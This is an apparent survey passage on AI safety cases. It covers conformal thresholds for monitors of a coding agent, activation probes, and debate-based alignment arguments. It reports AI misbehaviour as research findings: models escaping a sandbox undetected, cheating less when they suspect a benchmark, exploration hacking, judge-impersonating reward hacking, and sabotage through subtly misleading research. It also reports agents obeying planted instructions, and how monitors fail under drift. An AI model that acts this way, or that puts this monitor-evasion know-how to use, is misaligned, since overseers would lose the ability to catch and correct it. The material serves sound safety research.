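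### A threshold from harmful examples

Suppose the coding agent's company has *n* labelled harmful messages and wants its monitor to miss at most a share *a* of future ones. The company uses the monitor to score all *n* messages and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. It then calculates *k*, which is *a*(*n* + 1) rounded down, and flags every new message that scores at or above the *k*-th lowest.

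The guarantee needs exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration cases and future cases could be swapped in order without changing their joint probability. The proof has four steps:

1. Put the next harmful message together with the *n* calibration messages, and suppose that no two of the *n* + 1 scores are equal.
2. By exchangeability, the new message is equally likely to have the lowest score, the second lowest, and so on. Each rank has probability 1/(*n* + 1).
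3. The monitor misses the new message only if it scores below the *k*-th lowest calibration score. Its rank among the *n* + 1 messages is then *k* or lower.
4. The chance of this is *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at most *a*.

Ties can only reduce the chance of a miss, because the monitor flags a message that scores exactly at the threshold.

With 300 examples and a 5% target, *k* is 15.05 rounded down to 15, so the threshold is the 15th lowest score. The chance of missing the next harmful message is then at most 15/301, just under 5%.

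If *a*(*n* + 1) is below 1, *k* is zero and the company has to flag everything. A 1% target therefore needs at least 99 harmful examples, and a 0.1% target needs at least 999. At these minimums, *k* is 1, so the threshold is the lowest score of any harmful example. One mislabelled example could then lower the threshold and overwhelm the staff with false alarms.

### The average and the set in hand

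The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected. It has only one, and if the examples in that set happen to be easy to spot, the threshold will be too high. If the 300 examples are independent draws from a continuous range of scores, about 46% of possible sets give a true miss rate above 5%. With 99 examples and a 1% target, 37% of sets give a rate above 1%, and 14% give one above 2%.

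A safety case usually needs a claim about the threshold in use. The company can make one by setting the threshold at a lower rank, *r*, so that the true miss rate is below the target, *a*, with 95% confidence. The threshold is too high only if fewer than *r* of the examples come from the lowest-scoring share *a* of all harmful messages. The company can use the binomial distribution to calculate the chance of that, then choose the largest *r* that keeps it at or below 5%. With 300 examples and a 5% target miss rate, the threshold moves from the 15th lowest score to the 9th.

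For *r* = 1, the chance is (1 − *a*)ⁿ, the same formula as for a test with no failures. At 95% confidence, a 1% target therefore requires 299 harmful examples and a 0.1% target requires 2,995. Both are about three times as many as the averaged guarantee requires. This version also requires the examples to be independent, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability.

### Whole runs instead of single messages

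An agent can spread a leak over many messages, so the company may care more about whole runs. Conformal risk control extends the method to any loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the monitor gets stricter. For example, the loss could be 1 if the monitor lets through any harmful action in a run, or it could be the share of harmful actions that get through. The company picks the highest threshold at which

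(1 + total loss on the *n* calibration runs) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *a*

The added 1 treats the next run as a complete failure. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) proves the version in which each run either fails or doesn't. At the chosen threshold, at most *k* − 1 of the *n* calibration runs fail. If the next run fails, it is one of at most *k* failures among *n* + 1 exchangeable runs, and the chance of that is at most *k*/(*n* + 1).

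They used the method to decide how much of a model's written reasoning to keep before the first suspicious step. With a 5% limit on the chance of keeping an error, it kept 81.6% of the steps on a set of school maths problems. A method that accepts or rejects each solution as a whole kept 77.9%, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. This guarantee also holds only on average, so it doesn't limit the chance of keeping an error in a particular piece of reasoning.

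### Controlling false alarms

The same argument works in reverse for false alarms. The company scores *n* harmless messages and flags a new one only if it scores above the *k*-th highest. Harmless examples are easy to get because the coding agent produces 5,000 a day.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested this using about 40,000 public emails. They had three language models score the emails for phishing and spam, and reserved 2,000 legitimate ones for calibration, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. For comparison, they also chose thresholds the usual way, based on what worked on a separate validation set.

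| Model | Threshold | False alarms | Bad emails caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | Validation | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| | Conformal | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Validation | 4.0% | 93.8% |
| | Conformal | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | Validation | 1.5% | 88.7% |
| | Conformal | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal thresholds all met the target, but GPT-4o missed almost half of the bad emails at its threshold. It gave only ten different scores, so no threshold could bring its false-alarm rate close to the 1% limit without exceeding it. Averaging three varied answers per email produced finer scores, and the model then caught 73.2% of bad emails with 0.5% false alarms. BERT gave over a thousand different scores and lost almost no detection. A company that wants to calibrate a language-model monitor should probably first check how many different scores it gives.

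Bista and colleagues also match the response to how unusual an email's score is compared with those of harmless emails. An email scoring in the top 10% of that range goes to an analyst, and one in the top 1% goes to a specialist. The system automatically blocks one in the top 0.5%, but staff can reverse the block. For the coding agent, these limits would allow up to 500 harmless messages a day to trigger some response and up to 25 to be blocked, so the company would want stricter limits.

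None of this limits the miss rate. To control both error rates, the company can calculate one threshold from harmful examples and another from harmless ones. If the harmful examples give the higher threshold, any value between the two meets both targets. If they give the lower one, no single threshold is known to meet both, and people have to review the messages that score between the two thresholds.

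### Why most alarms may be false

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but harmful actions may be far rarer than that. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 95 of those:

| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

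In general, if a share *b* of actions is harmful, the miss rate is *m* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of alarms that are real is

*b*(1 − *m*) / (*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*)

In a simulation by Bista and colleagues, 2% of emails were bad, and about 78% of BERT's alarms were real. If only 1 email in 10,000 were bad, fewer than 2% of the same model's alarms would be real at the same threshold.

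This matters where a safety case relies on human reviewers. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in 99 alarms out of 100 may start to dismiss them, and could dismiss a real one. To avoid this, the company needs a false-alarm rate nearer 0.01%. Proving that rate at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent harmless examples. The agent produces about that many harmless messages in six days, but messages from the same task tend to resemble one another, so they amount to far fewer independent examples.

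### Activation monitors as alarms

Activation probes are detectors that read a model's internal activity and take little compute to run. Researchers often judge them by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe can score well on it and still work poorly as an alarm.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) audited activation monitors on four tasks: recognising high-stakes prompts, predicting whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, predicting whether an agent in AgentDojo would obey a planted instruction it had just read, and predicting whether a web agent would fail its task. Gao used harmless cases to set each threshold for false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%, applying the version of the guarantee that holds with 95% confidence.

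| Setting and monitor | AUROC | Caught at 5% limit | Caught at 10% limit | Actual false alarms at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts, probe plus text | 0.96 | 64% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Refusals, probe plus text | 0.93 | 72% | 78% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, main probe | 0.80 | 5% | 53% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, averaging probe | 0.92 (per attempt) | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Web agent, probe | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

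The averaging probe had the best AUROC on AgentDojo, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction. The sample is small, two cases short of the minimum Gao set in advance, but a useful alarm would still have caught some of them.

The main AgentDojo probe's threshold should have kept false alarms below 10%, but the probe flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases (19%), and a monitor that combined the probe with text flagged 15. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been less than 0.2%. Gao had frozen the model, the probe and the threshold, so the most likely explanation is that the test tasks differed from the calibration tasks.

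No threshold was valid for the web agent. A 5% false-alarm limit needs 59 independent harmless cases and a 10% limit needs 29, but the calibration set had only 23. A monitor without a threshold raises no alarms, and a careless writer could report this as a false-alarm rate of zero.

Gao also warns against counting errors per check. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per check will flag 40% of harmless tasks if it checks each one ten times, and 64% if it checks each one 20 times, assuming the checks are independent. The probes at OpenAI run on every token, so even with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 tokens, they could flag 63% of harmless runs of 10,000 tokens. Errors on neighbouring tokens are surely correlated, which would lower that figure, but the rate per token isn't enough to work out by how much. The simple remedy is to calibrate on the highest score in each run, counting each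 run as one example.

### How much a system must withhold

Conformal methods can also limit errors among the outputs that a system releases, by holding back the doubtful ones. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that this has a minimum price. Suppose a model is wrong on a share *μ* of questions, and at most a share *a* of its released answers may be wrong. If it releases a share *p* of its answers, the errors among them make up at most *ap* of the total. At worst, all the withheld answers are wrong, which adds 1 − *p*. So *μ* ≤ *ap* + (1 − *p*), and therefore

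share withheld ≥ (*μ* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

A model that is wrong 24% of the time must withhold at least 15.6% of its answers to keep the error rate among the rest to 10%. Only a more accurate model can lower that minimum, not more calibration data or a better statistical method.

Kotte tried 716 combinations of six open models with different datasets, confidence scores and targets of up to 20%. The best method certified 80 of them, or 11%, and none of those certificates was violated on the test data in the main run. Most of the other combinations could not be certified because the models were wrong too often.

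Harmful actions by an agent, by contrast, are rare. As with the audit of unflagged records, a monitor that misses every harmful action could still meet a target of this kind. Reviewers should therefore check which rate a conformal guarantee limits.

### When future cases are different

All these guarantees depend on exchangeability, and for misses there are several reasons to doubt it.

Companies have to create most of their harmful examples. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 23%, depending on how they produced the harmful test cases. A threshold calibrated on one kind of example may therefore be far too high for another.

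Mixing several kinds of example doesn't solve this, because the guarantee covers only the average across them. If 10% of the calibration messages are disguised leaks, a monitor can miss half of the disguised leaks and still meet a 5% target for its miss rate.

The inputs a monitor sees in deployment also drift from the data it was calibrated on. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one archive and tested it on another, its false-alarm rate was 2.1%, twice the target. Claude's rate stayed within the target whichever archive was used for calibration, so a change of source affects some monitors more than others.

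The problem can be worse for probes. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They used seven sets of questions, from trivia to biology and arithmetic, training and calibrating on six and testing on the seventh. Endorsing a wrong answer corresponds to a monitor's miss, and the probe was supposed to endorse at most 30% of wrong answers. With an ordinary threshold, it endorsed 34% on average. With a conformal threshold, the average was within the limit at 25%, but the rate was 47% or more on the worst fifth of test tasks.

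Azizian and colleagues traced the cause to the probes. Each probe measures the model's internal activity along one direction, and the directions that separate right from wrong answers were almost unrelated for most pairs of tasks. Calibration can change a probe's threshold but not its direction. A company that calibrates a probe while its agent writes code should therefore not assume that the guarantee still holds when the agent answers customers' emails.

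Agents also change. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening. In one test, described in 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), models tried to leave a simulated sandbox under a monitor that saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of all runs, and the 45% figure reflects skill at escaping as well as at avoiding the monitor. Even so, harmful examples from last year's model look like a poor guide to this year's model.

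An adversary can break exchangeability on purpose. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated language models on multiple-choice questions so that a short list of likely answers would include the right one 90% of the time. That rate fell to 74% when the models also saw other agents agree on a wrong answer. An attacker could lower the rate from 87% to 47% on a group of questions where the models were unsure, while the average over all questions stayed at 76%. A monitor that reads an agent's explanations may be open to similar pressure, and a company that tracks only the average could overlook the largest drops.

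### Models that suspect a test

AISI's tests are also relevant to whether harmful examples from an evaluation can substitute for real ones. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test. A model that considers this possibility may not act on it, and the evidence on what models do next is mixed.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did, and a wrong description of the purpose moved the results in the opposite direction.

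A small experiment points in the more worrying direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark. Its predecessor's rate hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers one artificial task, and its author calls the work very tentative.

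A bound on how often an agent misbehaves is unreliable if the agent misbehaves more or less often in testing than in deployment. A bound on the monitor's miss rate is less affected because it concerns only the harmful cases, however many there are. It fails if the harmful cases in deployment differ from those in the calibration set. A model that suspects a test may hold back its most careful attempts, leaving mostly clumsy ones for calibration. A red team can get more examples by instructing a model to misbehave, but an instructed model has no need to hide its purpose from the people who instructed it.

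### What the repairs cost

The most direct way to handle drift is to recalibrate. Bista and colleagues recommend a strict order after any change to the monitor: freeze it, collect fresh examples, score them, set the new threshold, and only then deploy. Recalibrating for false alarms takes little effort, because the company can draw a random sample of the agent's current work and have people confirm that it is harmless.

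The main obstacle to a guarantee on misses is getting fresh examples of harmful actions. The company can't use the harmful actions that its monitor caught last month, since these leave out the ones it missed, and the resulting threshold would be too high. It would have to check a random sample of all actions. Even an averaged guarantee of 1% takes 99 examples, and if 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, finding that many means reviewing about a million actions.

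Repeated recalibration also lowers overall confidence, just as combining several bounds does. If the company sets a new threshold every month and wants 95% confidence in all 12 together, a 1% target requires at least 546 harmful examples a month instead of 299.

Other methods adjust for a known shift. If disguised leaks make up 10% of the calibration set but 50% of real leaks, the company can give each disguised example more weight. By a standard rule of thumb, 1,000 weighted examples would then be equivalent to about 360 unweighted ones. The company has to know the 50% figure, and weighting can't help with a kind of leak that the calibration set lacks. It also doesn't help in the case Hu and Su studied, where the questions stayed the same and only the model's scores changed.

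Adaptive methods need no such estimate, because they move the threshold after each observed error. Kotte found that one of them cut violations under gradual drift from 15 in 25 settings to 1. (The published formula moves the threshold the wrong way after an error, but this is presumably a misprint, given that result.) But when Kotte calibrated on one dataset and switched to another, both the fixed and the adaptive method missed the target in 14 of 16 trials. The models were wrong on 40–84% of the new questions, so meeting the 10% target would have meant withholding at least a third of the answers.

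A stricter procedure had no violations in the same 16 trials. It withholds an answer whenever it can't certify the risk, and on easier data it still released 65–97% of answers. But someone must find out whether every answer was right, including the withheld ones. Kotte proves that no procedure can keep such a guarantee under arbitrary change if it gets feedback only on the answers it releases. An agent's monitor would get even less feedback, because the company may never find out that an action the monitor allowed was harmful.

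The last option is to assume a limit on the shift and plan for the worst case within it. If the probability of any event differs by at most ε between calibration and deployment, the error rate is at most *a* + ε. In the example with disguised leaks, ε is 0.4, so a 1% target becomes a limit of 41%. If the company knows that no kind of leak has become more than five times as common, the limit is 5 × 1%, or 5%. To bring that limit down to 1%, the company has to calibrate for 0.2%, which takes at least 499 harmful examples. If an attacker uses a kind of leak that the calibration set lacks, ε can be 1, and neither method guarantees an error rate below 100%.

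Azizian and colleagues tried a similar cautious method for tasks that differ from one another. The share of wrong answers that the probe accepted fell to 9% on average and to 23% at the 80th percentile across tasks, within the 30% target. But the probe accepted only 24% of right answers, compared with 56% under the standard conformal threshold. A monitor with those error rates would stop about three quarters of an agent's harmless work.

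## A theorem about training inside an alignment safety case: debate

Sandboxes, policies and monitors limit the damage a model can do, however it was trained. Researchers at AISI have sketched a safety case whose central theorem is about the training, and links good play in a debate game to correct answers. Clymer and colleagues would class this as an argument that the AI is trustworthy, not that controls would stop it from causing harm.

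### How debate works

Debate is a game that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems, often copies of one model, argue about an answer before a weaker judge, and the winner gets the reward.

The judge doesn't need to understand the whole answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. One debater writes the code, and the other claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first debater traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a call to a library, until they disagree only about which version of the library is in use. A person can check that quickly without reading the rest of the code.

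The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, debate would reward honesty even on tasks that people can't check directly.

### The four claims

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model for its own research. The model works in an offline data centre for 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main worry is sabotage, such as faked results. The case makes four claims:

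1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the game, where neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the model's answers are wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low in deployment.
4. The setting tolerates the errors that remain.

Only some of this rests on complexity theory:

| Part of the case | Proposed support | Main gap |
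|---|---|---|
| Good play is possible with realistic computing power (claim 1) | Proof | Whether training can find it |
| Training has settled down (claim 1) | Experiment | It may have settled on poor play |
| The model has explored enough (claim 1) | An "exploration guarantee" | Nobody knows how to get one |
| Good play gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive debate (claim 2) | Proof | The proof's assumptions |
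| Small errors don't change the outcome (claim 2) | None yet | Whether this holds for real research questions |
| The human judgements are good enough (claim 2) | Trial debates | Biases nobody has noticed |
| Honesty persists (claim 3) | Continued training, correctly set up | Fails if a few errors are enough for disaster |
| A few errors are tolerable (claim 4) | Threat modelling and a calculation | Coordinated errors |

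Pfau's 2025 talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, presented this kind of breakdown as a way to divide alignment into smaller problems that different people can work on at once, some by proof and some by experiment. The breakdown also partly addresses the objection from Feakins and colleagues to judging only finished models, since much of the evidence here is about how the developer trains the model.

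### Flaws that neither side can find

The original theory of debate gave both debaters unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into hard ones. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater says it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. At least one of those ten claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to find out which, and no known method does that in a reasonable time.

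Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided it by making one debater write out the complete argument. The other debater points to a step, and the judge checks only that step. If human judgements are consistent, the judge needs a constant number of them, however long the argument is. If human judgements vary, the number needed grows with *K*², where *K* measures how strongly small changes in the judgements affect the result. In this second case, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and repeating the debate raises that figure. The proof for this case is machine-checked in Lean.

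The theorem requires a complete argument to exist in a form that people could check if they had enough time. It also requires the debaters to predict human judgements accurately.

### What the prover-estimator theorem guarantees

The AISI sketch relies on a later protocol, prover-estimator debate, which doesn't need the complete argument. A prover splits the question into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the next question, and the process repeats until it reaches a question that a human judges.

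The estimator can win without finding the flaw. In the example with ten ranges, it can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't identify the false claim either, so it can't pick out a probability that is badly wrong. But if an honest prover has the answers and the estimator gives a false probability, the prover can follow the error down until the estimator contradicts itself or a human contradicts it. The rewards grow at each level, so this final win outweighs any earlier losses.

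This works only if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability *e* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ*e*. If two thirds of published studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. If only 50 of 99 do, ρ is 50, because a single bad study could reverse the majority.

For questions drawn from a fixed distribution and debates with *d* levels, let δ = ε/ρ^(*d*+1). The theorem assumes:

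- Human judgement gives one fixed answer to each question at the bottom level, and these answers define what is correct.
- Some prover within the allowed class of models can answer the original question and all its subclaims, except on at most a share δ of questions.
- The prover's arguments are ρ-stable, again with at most a share δ of exceptions.
- The estimator may use more computing power than the prover, by a factor that grows with 1/δ² and exponentially with the number of subclaims per level.
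- The estimator responds to any prover almost as well as possible, and the prover does almost as well as possible against those responses. "Almost" means that the average payoff is less than δ below the best available.

The prover then answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. The exceptions account for 2ε of the 5ε, the estimator's imperfect probabilities for ε, and the imperfect equilibrium for less than 2ε.

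These conditions are demanding. With ρ = 4, five levels and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers, but δ is about 2.4 in a million. Payoffs run from −1 to 1, so a developer would struggle to measure a difference that small, let alone show that no untried strategy would gain that much. The factor 1/δ², about 170 billion, is an upper limit, and a good estimator may need far less. Even so, it is hard to justify calling the two players' computing power "comparable", as Brown-Cohen and colleagues do.

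The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has, so training has to find the estimator some other way.

AISI calls this an asymptotic guarantee because it applies only as training approaches an ideal limit. *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, the institute's research agenda, treats such guarantees as one part of a safety case, alongside tests of the model's behaviour and study of its internals.

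An earlier preprint of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong, and three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the error. A safety case that cited the preprint would have had to change. Barnes praised the mathematics in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), but said it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol can't distinguish a true but unstable argument from a false one, so it rejects both. This is safe, but it may leave many useful questions unanswered.

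### Recent results in complexity theory

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard a basic logic problem is, which many other results had assumed. The debate theorems don't depend on that conjecture or on any other assumption that a problem is hard. A fast way to factor numbers would invalidate the example with ten ranges, but it would help the honest debater.

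In another, more important October result, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the estimator with a critic who can either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or choose a subclaim to debate further. If the original claim is false and the argument is stable enough, a critic who chooses subclaims at random, with suitable probabilities, has a chance of at least 1/ρ^*d* of reaching a false one at the bottom.

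With ρ = 4 and five levels, a single debate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a false claim, so about 3,100 debates would expose it with 95% probability. Checking everything would take far more work. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, there are about 9.5 billion questions at the bottom level.

This protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for each question rather than only on average. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, requesting judgements without any information about how people reach them. This limit is measured in the number of judgements requested, so a faster algorithm can't overturn it.

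Debate may not be necessary for stable problems. Chen, Kalai and Xi (*How to Avoid Debate*, 2026) point out that debate needs two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. They designed four protocols in which a single AI proves its answer to a weak verifier. The protocols apply to computations that tolerate a small share of wrong human judgements, or to those where the black box has a simple algebraic structure. Two of the four are secure only against a cheating AI with limited computing power, so new algorithms could matter more for those two.

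### Does training reach good play?

Before 2026, most positive results for debate came from experiments in which the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate as a training method without that advantage. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on maths problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, it also saw a critique by a second copy of the model, which received more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

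Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held steady. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers.

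This is good evidence that debate can improve training, but weaker evidence for claim 1. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through, and neither side seemed to improve much after that, which suggests that training had settled. But a quarter of the answers were still wrong, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why training settled short of what the same model could achieve.

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the AISI sketch, has done worse. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on it and found that the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. They conclude that incentives that work at equilibrium don't reliably lead training to that equilibrium. Their models had limited capacity, and more capable ones might do better, but this is the more direct test of the sketch's assumption.

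A model might also deliberately avoid trying certain good strategies, so that training can't reinforce them. This is called exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a guarantee against it a major gap. They suggest, among other ideas, freezing the prover and training the critic further. If the prover's reward then falls sharply, the prover was not playing as well as it seemed. A steady reward is weaker evidence that the prover was playing well, since the critic may be holding back too.

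Kenton and colleagues told some models to give wrong answers, and training overrode the instruction, but an instruction is a mild test. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes 14-billion-parameter models that researchers trained to resist reinforcement learning. Getting them to resist reliably took a lot of work, and their written reasoning revealed that they were resisting. It is still unknown whether a model would start resisting without such training.

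### Judges that debaters can fool

The theorem takes human judgement as the standard of truth, so it does not protect against mistakes that people make consistently. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They also plan to use an AI that imitates human judges, which could introduce its own errors. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people and weaker AI judges respond differently to debate, which is a direct problem for that plan.

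Critics can learn to fool judges too. When Kenton and colleagues put no limit on the critic's length, it wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain subtle errors. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. A further reply from the solver helped the judge, but the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues think judge-hacking is likely unless developers restrict the debaters.

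In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that, without training, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer can measure this on problems with known answers, but debate is meant for problems without them.

### From few errors to no disaster

For claim 3, the company keeps debating the model's answers and actions during deployment and retrains it at short intervals. If *L* is the most harm one decision can do, *k* is the number of decisions between updates, and ε′ is the error rate that debate leaves, the total loss over *T* decisions is of order

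*Lk*√*T* + *L*ε′*T*

Averaged over all the decisions, the first term shrinks as the deployment goes on but the second does not, so the company still needs claim 4.

Suppose a research run involves 1,000 actions, 1% of them bad on average, and successful sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If bad actions occurred independently, about 2 runs in 10 million would contain 30 or more. But the prover-estimator theorem limits only the average. A model that took 30 bad actions in a third of its runs and none in the others would have the same 1% average. A guarantee for each question, like that of Li and colleagues, would help if training could achieve it.

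Correct answers can also do harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can usually win with many different true arguments, and can choose among them to serve a hidden aim. In the paper's model of the 2023 protocol, a debater shifts its probability estimates by too little to lose the debate, and the information these shifts carry can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Buhl and colleagues raise a similar worry about research papers that are accurate but subtly misleading.

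They conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques", though they think better protocols and exploration guarantees could make it much stronger. Even then, the argument would cover only settings where disaster takes many bad actions. It would not cover the coding agent with access to secret files, which can leak a password with a single upload.

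## Whether these pieces are a middle ground: the arguments

The debate theorem and the sandbox proofs are about very different things, but a developer would use them in the same way, as one rigorous step in a case that otherwise rests on tests and judgement. Anyone who sees such steps as a middle ground between testing AI systems and proving them safe has to defend four premises:

1. A proof or a bound removes real doubt.
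2. The properties that people can specify cover important risks.
3. The risk outside the proofs and bounds does not dominate.
4. The cost is acceptable.

Advocates of provable safety and their critics dispute all four, but their debate is mostly about proofs far more ambitious than one about a gateway.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of the provable-safety agenda. It proposes that an AI system come with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof or a bound showing that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

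They think tests alone can't give enough assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while modern engineering theory has brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

Even so, Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a safety case may combine empirical and theoretical arguments. They expect a world model to become necessary once AI systems substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some autonomy, and today's frontier models have passed that point.

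Each of the three parts comes in levels:

| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, only implicit assumptions | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the property holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: human judges' intuitions | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people want, in every context |
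| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 4: automated search for failures | 9: a proof, or a sound bound on the chance of failure |

Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, and that one system can mix levels. The partial guarantees in earlier sections fall roughly here:

| Guarantee | World model | Specification | Verifier |
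|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation proof for a kernel or hypervisor | 3: experts' description of the processor | 3 | 9 |
| PocketFlow's permission proof | 5 for the AI's choices, 0 for routes around the framework | 3 | 9 |
| Tether | 5 for the agent's choice of actions, tests for what each command does | 3 | 9 for the rules, 3–4 for Isolate |
| Confidence bound or conformal threshold | 0: future cases resemble the sample | 1: people label the harmful cases | No clear place |
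| Debate theorem | 0 | 1: human judgement | 6 is the nearest |

The proofs already reach the level the agenda requires of a verifier, but they fall short on the world model and especially on the specification. Statistical bounds don't fit the scale well because they are quantitative but rest on sampling, which Dalrymple and colleagues class as empirical assessment.

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the world model to include every effect relevant to the specification. Few effects are relevant to a narrow specification, so a proof about a gateway could meet the definition for one small property. They recommend starting with such properties, and their examples include a machine that nobody can log into without the right credentials and AI hardware with a provable off switch. They therefore disagree with supporters of the middle ground mostly about what a developer may deploy before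 anyone has proved the larger properties.

### ARIA's change of direction

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has put this agenda into practice. Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. ARIA first aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. ARIA wanted quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

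In an interview published in November (ARIA, 2025), the programme's leadership explained why it had stopped choosing a team for the machine-learning part. That team would have used frontier AI to help experts model complex real-world systems and to train verifiable autonomous systems. The programme also widened its work on tools from the control of physical systems to the verification of software and hardware.

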